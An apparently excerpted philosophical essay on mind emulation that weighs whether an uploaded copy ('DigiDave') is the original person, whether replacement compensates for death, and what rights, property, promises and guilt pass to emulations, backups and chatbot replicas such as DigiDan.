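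Weir replies with the example of amethyst, which people once believed could prevent drunkenness. Someone who prizes it for that reason can sensibly stop prizing it on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on why people value their own survival. Those who value it because they think it is a deep fact with a definite yes or no answer are like the amethyst's owner. I suspect that many people are, given how hard it is to accept that "will I wake up?" might have no answer. But someone who has always thought of herself as a bundle of memories and projects could reasonably side with Sosa.

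Even if Weir is right about this, the dilemma doesn't give Dave a reason to prefer his biological life to the emulation. If identity is just continuity, that was true before the scan too, so waking up in his own bed never gave him anything deeper. Parfit admitted that he wouldn't look forward to his replica's life as he looks forward to his own, but suggested that this kind of anticipation may be groundless even in the ordinary case. He found his own death less depressing when he redescribed it as the absence of certain connections between later experiences and present ones. So the dilemma makes a thousand extra years worth less than advertised, but it also makes the next ten years at home worth less. It is a good argument against paying a great deal for immortality, but it gives Dave little help in choosing between the two continuers.

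A transhumanist could take the other side of the dilemma and say that identity is something over and above continuity. Survival can then matter as much as people think, but it becomes very hard to know whether anyone survives a scan. Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading is meant to show that a person can survive uploading, without relying on any particular theory of identity. Weir objects that someone could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive worse head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive having all of it replaced by Lego. Chalmers would reply that chips, unlike bricks, do the neurons' work. Weir answers that this helps only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

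The objection works against anyone who holds that being Dave is a further fact, because such a fact could change while every function stayed the same. Weir adds that a superintelligent computer couldn't settle the matter either, since more calculation wouldn't reveal a fact that doesn't follow from the physical and psychological ones. Dave would have to trust the clinic, whereas a religious believer with a similar view of the self can trust God to get her to the next world.

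The remaining option is to give up the promise of personal survival and recommend emulation for the sake of relation R alone. Bostrom has said that preserving identity "is not everything" and that it might be enough if some parts of us survive and flourish. Weir accepts that this position is coherent but thinks it will appeal to few people. He finds the idea of leaving behind digital replicas who aren't him unsettling, and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. These are his own preferences, and Parfit's arguments don't establish how strongly we should care about relation R, so someone with different preferences needn't be mistaken.

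Weir is more convincing about what kind of emulation such a person should want. Relation R weakens as memories, aims and character change, so a DigiDave who kept Dave's ordinary intelligence and dislike of olives would give Dave more of what matters than one the clinic had improved beyond recognition.

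## Whether an equally valuable emulation makes up for the loss of the original

Relation R concerns what Dave has reason to want for himself. A stranger could ask only whether the same events leave the world worse. Suppose Dave is fifty and has thirty good years ahead of him. The scan kills him, and DigiDave wakes up and has thirty years that are just as good. Suppose also that DigiDave is conscious, has full moral status and isn't Dave.

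Dave loses thirty good years and DigiDave gains thirty, so the total is the same as before. But compensation normally goes to whoever suffered the loss. If a driver wrecks Dave's car and then buys an equally good one for a stranger, the number of cars is unchanged, but Dave has not been compensated. DigiDave's thirty years seem to be like the stranger's car, in that they are well worth having but Dave gets none of them.

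### Counting good lives

Philosophers have mostly debated replacement in connection with farm animals. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since pigs would hardly exist without it. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) calls the reasoning behind this the replaceability argument. According to this argument, killing an animal does no harm overall if its replacement wouldn't otherwise have existed and has as pleasant a life as the first animal would have had.

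Utilitarians can disagree about this, depending on whose welfare they count. On the total view, we should produce as much welfare as possible, even by creating beings who wouldn't otherwise exist. Sentient beings are then like jugs, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can be poured into another without spilling. Singer warns against taking this comparison too seriously, because pleasure can't exist without someone to feel it. On the prior existence view, we should count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide.

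On the total view, replacing Dave with DigiDave is neutral. If DigiDave would live a year longer than Dave, the replacement is an improvement, and the clinic would have a reason to scan Dave against his will. The prior existence view avoids this result because DigiDave exists only if the clinic makes him, so his good years can't count in favour of making him. But the same reasoning excludes his bad years, so a clinic that knew its emulation would wake in unending pain would have no reason, for the emulation's sake, not to run it.

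Singer's answer is that beings who see themselves as existing over time, and want to go on doing so, aren't replaceable. An animal that is conscious but not self-aware expects nothing when it falls asleep. If a farmer killed it painlessly in the night and put a similar one in its place, this would be no different for the animal from ordinary sleep. Dave, however, goes to bed with plans, and those plans fail if he dies.

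The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this doesn't protect Dave if we should maximise the satisfaction of preferences. DigiDave will want to live just as much as Dave did, so his satisfied desire could replace Dave's frustrated one. Singer replies that creating a desire and then satisfying it isn't a gain in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. A new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only clears the debt. On this account, DigiDave's happy life clears the debt created by his own desires but doesn't make up for Dave's unmet desire to live.

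McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this reply fails. If satisfying a desire only removes something bad and adds nothing good, no life can be better than neutral, and since everybody dies with some desires unmet, it would be better if nobody were born. To avoid this problem, Singer added value that doesn't depend on preferences, such as the value of love, knowledge or happiness. But if the happiness in a new life can outweigh that life's unmet desires, it can presumably also outweigh Dave's desire to live, at least if there are enough new lives. A clinic could easily create enough of them by running one file a thousand times.

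McMahan still thinks that people aren't replaceable, for different reasons. He measures Dave's interest in a future good by how good it will be and by how closely Dave's mind now is connected to his mind when the good arrives. A newborn baby has only a weak interest in its future, whereas Dave's is strong. McMahan also thinks that the reason to give somebody a benefit is stronger than the reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone new. For example, we could save a twenty-year-old who will live to eighty, or create a person who will live to sixty. Either choice produces sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each.

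Large numbers could outweigh even a much stronger reason, so McMahan adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he thinks that in practice it rules out replacing people. This explains why the clinic may not scan an unwilling Dave to make a hundred happy emulations.

The constraint gives less reason to object when Dave volunteers, or when he is dying anyway and the scan takes only his last hour. If he is dying, the clinic has a good reason to make DigiDave, provided that creating a happy person is good, as McMahan thinks. DigiDave's life then adds something good, but it doesn't make the death any less bad for Dave, who would still have been better off with a cure.

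DigiDave differs importantly from a replacement pig because he takes over many of Dave's aims. Dave wanted his daughter to finish university and his wife to be looked after, and DigiDave wants these things too and can see to them. Goldwater mentions that a person might want an upload for this reason even if the upload would be somebody else. But Dave also wanted to go sailing with his daughter himself, and DigiDave can't satisfy that desire if he isn't Dave. So Dave's death leaves fewer of his desires unmet if DigiDave follows him than if a stranger does. A follower of Parfit might say that, with DigiDave there, hardly any of the desires that matter go unmet.

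### Valuing Dave and valuing what is good about him

Many people feel that the sum leaves something out even before they consider Dave's desires. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation applies to statues and old buildings as well as people. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Curators who would happily melt down a fine bronze to cast a slightly finer one value the bronze only for its beauty. Someone who values it as the particular thing it is would regret losing it, however good the new one was.

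Cohen distinguishes this from valuing a thing because of its special relation to oneself. A woman may treasure her grandmother's chipped mug without thinking a museum should want it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, Cohen mostly discusses the value of particular things and doesn't treat the bias as absolute. Enough extra value could therefore justify a replacement, but something would still be lost.

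If Cohen is right, someone who never met Dave can regret his death as the loss of that man, even if the total value is unchanged. But this view may seem only to favour whatever existed first. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid this problem by arguing that a thing's own properties warrant keeping it. Dave and DigiDave have nearly the same properties, so they would warrant roughly equal protection. That wouldn't justify replacing one with the other, just as keeping a promise to one friend doesn't entitle you to break an equally serious promise to another.

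Sympathisers also disagree about why replacement is a loss. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022) distinguishes three explanations of the intuition and argues that one of them, "object-affecting" conservatism, can solve problems that the other two face. Dave had a future to lose, which explains the loss in his case more simply than any account that must also cover bronzes.

Cohen's bias also applies to DigiDave, because once he exists, he is a particular valuable being. Suppose the clinic discovers that it can revive Dave from frozen tissue, but only by wiping the computer that DigiDave runs on. Someone who regretted the original exchange on Cohen's grounds would have the same sort of reason to regret this one.

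### The widow and the emulation

Love seems to involve valuing a particular person in just this way. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* describes parents who are offered another child, Eva, in exchange for their own small child, Ada. Eva has every quality they value in Ada, but loving parents would presumably refuse, even if they found no fault in Eva. Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* gives a real example of people who were tempted by a substitute. The owners of a dog called Missy paid for a $2.3 million research project to clone her. Grau reports that they accepted that the clone wouldn't be Missy, but seemed to think it would be the next best thing.

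Dave's widow could take a similar view of DigiDave. She might enjoy his jokes, defend him against the clinic and still cry for her husband. These responses are consistent because she can respect DigiDave for his qualities while loving Dave as the man she married. Grau's dissertation, *The Irreplaceability of Persons* (2003), argues that valuing loved ones as tokens, not types, is reasonable and needs no revision.

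DigiDave's position is more painful than Eva's because he remembers his wedding, or seems to, and loves the grieving woman in front of him, while Eva doesn't remember being Ada. The woman owes him the respect due to any person, and no doubt some tact, but she doesn't owe him marriage or love, because DigiDave can have full moral status without having a right to any particular person's love.

Parfit thought love could carry over to a duplicate. He imagined moving to a community where people regularly let a machine destroy and replicate them, and falling in love there with a woman called Mary Smith. He thought he would love her replica and that he ought to. Milligan (2013) discusses Parfit's worry that people who deny this haven't considered the psychological pressure they would feel if they had lost someone and the duplicate were standing in front of them. Dave's widow might well be living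 with DigiDave as her husband within a month. But that would be poor evidence that she had lost nothing, since widows also come to love second husbands, and that doesn't show that the first has returned.

Her refusal to accept a substitute is weak evidence too, since people also refuse substitutes for mugs. Virtually everyone regards some object as irreplaceable, and *Identity, relation r, and what matters* (1996) challenges Parfit by proposing that they do so because they regard some person as irreplaceable. If so, someone who won't accept a copy of her grandmother's mug is committed to thinking that a copy of her grandmother wouldn't be an acceptable substitute either. But a follower of Parfit could reply that if attachment alone can make a chipped mug seem irreplaceable, it may also be all that makes Dave seem irreplaceable.

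A better test is a case in which nobody is attached to the original. Suppose Dave is a hermit with no family or friends, and the clinic destructively scans him in his sleep without asking. DigiDave wakes up in an identical virtual cabin and enjoys the birdsong. If DigiDave isn't Dave, most people would still say that the clinic did something terrible to Dave. Other people's attachment can't explain that judgment, but Dave's own interest in living explains it well, without any appeal to the special value of particulars.

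So the widow probably grieves both for herself, because she has lost her husband, and for Dave, because he has lost thirty years. Her grief for herself could fade if she grew close to DigiDave, but her grief for Dave would remain appropriate however happy she and DigiDave were together, unless Parfit is right that Dave lost little by being replaced.

### Running the same life twice

Emulation also raises the question of whether a second copy of the same life adds anything. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines Alice, Bob and other 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains, with just enough time left to scan them. Each emulation will live in a sealed computer, where its simulated surroundings are rich enough for a good life and it affects no one outside. Every run of an emulation uses the same random numbers, so if Alice's emulation is run twice, the two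 lives match in every detail. Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious and that each emulation of Alice is still Alice.

If each life has value V and values add up, running Alice's life N times is worth N × V, the same as running the lives of N different people. On this view, the clinic should spend its whole budget on Alice, because copying one scan is cheaper than making N scans. Kent describes two views that reject this. According to "replication futility", repeats add nothing, so running Alice twice is worth only V, while running Alice and Bob once each is worth 2V. According to the weaker "replication inferiority", running Alice twice is worth less than running Alice and Bob, but may be worth more than running Alice once. He finds no good reason to care whether the lives run side by side or one after another.

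The best argument for futility is that two identical runs may not be two lives. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter. That number is also hard to determine. We could count one computer as several running in parallel by treating each wire as a bundle of thinner wires, but this surely wouldn't multiply the people inside.

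Kent's case for inferiority relies more on intuition. He finds it hard to believe that creating a billion identical Alices would be as good as creating a billion different people. He would be glad of an extra year of life as an emulation, but barely more glad to learn that the same year would also run somewhere else. The usual account of diminishing returns, that we tire of oranges as we eat more of them, doesn't explain this, because nobody outside the emulations meets any of the Alices and the eleventh Alice doesn't remember the other ten. It may also be somewhat unfair to give Alice many lives when Bob could have had one.

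If two Alices differ only in that one briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, that difference can hardly be worth a whole extra life. So anyone who accepts futility should also think that nearly identical lives add very little, and then has to say how similar is too similar. Kent sees that this matters in practice, because an artificial intelligence told to maximise the number of emulated lives might find the life that takes the fewest resources to run and run it everywhere. But he also warns that people could use a measure of similarity to devalue groups they dislike, and suggests that a sensible measure would treat any two humans alive today as infinitely different.

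None of this gives us a reason to discount DigiDave's life. The past he shares with Dave happened only once, and his own thirty years don't repeat any of Dave's, because Dave never lived the thirty years he would have had. Even if the scan is harmless and BioDave survives, he and DigiDave soon have different experiences. Replication would matter only if the clinic ran the same sealed thirty years again.

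If an equally valuable emulation did make up for the loss of the original, we would have to separate the value of creating a second life from the treatment of someone who already exists. Suppose a technician tortures two identical emulations in step with each other and says that the second torture adds nothing. If two people are suffering, this does not excuse him, because each has a claim of his own. If there is only one set of experiences, he may be right, but only because there was never a second victim. Someone could therefore see little point in creating a duplicate of a person and still think that, once both exist, each matters as much as anybody else.

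### Restoring a person from an old copy

Emulations could also keep backups, which might make their deaths less serious than ours. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines two conscious AI neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, who pay for a backup every year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a copy made in March. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Alaleh has to tell her what happened in between, and Shriya has to retake her knitting course.

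Shriya has lost five months of her life, or perhaps only her memory of them. If her last backup had been made ten years before the accident, she would have lost much more. If it had been made when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different woman, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death and being the same person may therefore be matters of degree for beings who can be restored from backups.

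He then imagines a fire in which the firefighters can save either you and your spouse or your neighbours Shriya and Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago. He suggests they should probably save the humans. If restoration counts as survival, comparing the years lost supports this view. If you and your spouse each had forty years left, you would lose eighty years between you, while Shriya and Alaleh would lose fourteen months, so the humans' loss would be nearly seventy times as great. With backups from ten years ago, it would be four times as great.

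But if the restored Shriya is a new person, the Shriya in the burning house would lose everything by dying, just as you would. A successor with her memories would console her friends, which might be enough to break a tie, but it wouldn't save her. So people who think that DigiDave isn't Dave can't assume that a backup makes Shriya's death less serious.

Biological theorists might still have a reason to treat the cases differently. They think Dave dies in a destructive scan because he is an organism. Shriya was never an organism, so she may be the kind of thing that can stop on one machine and start again on another. The same could be true of DigiDave, who might survive being restored from a file even though Dave didn't survive the scan that created it.

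Schwitzgebel worries that if irreplaceable humans always come first, being impossible to restore becomes a privilege, and AI persons lose some of their equality. He raises the same worry about subsidising healthcare more heavily for humans. Saving whoever would lose most is compatible with equal status, and doctors already treat the patient in greater danger first. But it would be unfair to give emulations lower priority because they can be backed up if they couldn't afford the backups. Schwitzgebel asks whether the public should pay for them. He also thinks somebody who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it, because the deletion puts her at risk.

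### DigiDave's rights and Dave's house

Shriya's friends also have to decide what belongs to the person who comes back. In Schwitzgebel's story, the restored Shriya keeps her possessions, and DigiDave will probably expect to keep Dave's. Chalmers considers a case where the scan leaves BioDave unharmed. He says that DigiDave "presumably has some rights", though it is natural to think that he doesn't have BioDave's. BioDave has a claim to Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave. Chalmers adds that if Dave survives equally as both men, whether they have the same rights becomes an uncomfortable question.

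DigiDave's moral status gives him rights against torture and deletion whoever he is. Some of the other claims can reach him by another route.

| Claim or burden | Could DigiDave have it without being Dave? |
|---|---|
| Not to be tortured or deleted | Yes, because of his moral status |
| Dave's house | Yes, if Dave gives or leaves it to him |
| Dave's marriage | No, though he and the widow could marry |
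| Dave's debts and promises | Yes, if he takes them on |
| Dave's guilt | Probably not |

Dave could leave DigiDave the house in his will if the law allowed emulations to own property. DigiDave would then own it as a son might, and his claim would compete with those of Dave's daughter and his creditors. If DigiDave were Dave, nobody would inherit anything, because the owner would still be alive. A cautious patient could sign a will before the scan so that the emulation got the house whether or not the court considered them the same person. If the clinic ran two emulations, the emulations could sell the house and split the money.

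A marriage can't be left to someone in a will, because it needs the consent of both people. If the scan kills Dave and DigiDave isn't Dave, Dave's wife is a widow and is free to marry anyone, including DigiDave. If the scan leaves Dave unharmed, he is still her husband, and DigiDave isn't, even though he remembers the wedding.

Debts are easier to deal with, because the law could treat Dave's debts like those of anyone who dies and collect them from his estate. Without such a rule, Dave could escape his mortgage by uploading while DigiDave kept the house, and banks would soon stop lending to people who might upload. DigiDave and the people Dave made promises to could also agree that DigiDave will take on those promises.

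It is less clear whether DigiDave should honour Dave's promises without such an agreement. In Schwitzgebel's story, Shriya promised to lecture in China, but the restored Shriya doesn't remember promising and dreads going. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go if her backup is five months old, and maybe not if it is five years old. DigiDave has less of an excuse, because he remembers what Dave promised and can see that people are relying on it. But that may only give him a reason to help, as someone might cover a dead colleague's lectures.

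Guilt is the hardest of these to pass on. Suppose Dave stole from his employer a year before the scan. DigiDave remembers doing it and still has the character that led to it. But if he isn't Dave, he has never stolen anything, and no agreement can change that. Someone who volunteers to serve a friend's prison sentence for theft doesn't become a thief. It would also be strange, after a harmless scan, for BioDave and DigiDave each to serve a full sentence for the same theft.

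Schwitzgebel gives an argument for not holding the restored Shriya responsible for a crime the original committed in July. If somebody had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, the second Shriya wouldn't have been responsible for what the first one did in July, and it is hard to see why waiting until August should make her responsible. This is persuasive, but it covers only crimes committed after the copy was made, so it doesn't apply to DigiDave, who was scanned after the theft.

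A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that people who didn't mind being replaced could commit crimes and then switch to an innocent successor. The commenter would therefore punish the successor, or divide the punishment among several copies. That is a good reason to want some deterrent, but it doesn't show that the successor is guilty. A court could remove much of the temptation by taking back any stolen money Dave left to DigiDave, since it never belonged to Dave.

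### Digital replicas of people today

Nobody can yet test these rules on an emulation, but people already make chatbots that imitate particular individuals. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) describe DigiDan, a chatbot that Strasser and several colleagues made by training the language model GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Even experts struggled to tell its answers to philosophical questions from Dennett's own, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance.

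DigiDan copied Dennett's words rather than the workings of his brain, so it is far from an emulation. Karpus and Strasser nevertheless think such a replica might extend a "sliver" of a person. They start from Parfit's idea that psychological connections come in degrees. If these connections don't require consciousness, a chatbot shaped by Dennett's beliefs might have a few of them with him. If they do, the chatbot could still pass some of his beliefs on to the people who talk to it, much as a book does.

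They infer that claims might come in degrees too. If a replica of a dead musician writes a song, part of the song may belong to the musician. Ownership would bring responsibility, so someone who agreed to have a replica should answer for at least some of what it does. They find it repugnant to hold people responsible for replicas made without their consent, however close the likeness, but leave open how to avoid this. They also want replicas to disclose that they are digital and how weak their connection to the original is, so that nobody mistakes their remarks for the original person's views.

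A follower of Parfit could apply the same idea to DigiDave, who is connected to Dave much more closely than any chatbot. DigiDave might then deserve some blame for the theft without being Dave. But the comparison with DigiDan doesn't extend to DigiDave's own rights. A person can care what happens to DigiDan without thinking it could suffer, because Dennett had an interest in who spoke in his name. He and the researchers agreed that no third party would have access to the chatbot and that it wouldn't outlive him, and the researchers deleted it when he died.

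Dave couldn't make the same arrangement for DigiDave. He could forbid the clinic to run his file, and the clinic should respect that. But once DigiDave was awake, Dave's signature wouldn't give the clinic permission to delete him, because Dave can't consent to somebody else's death.
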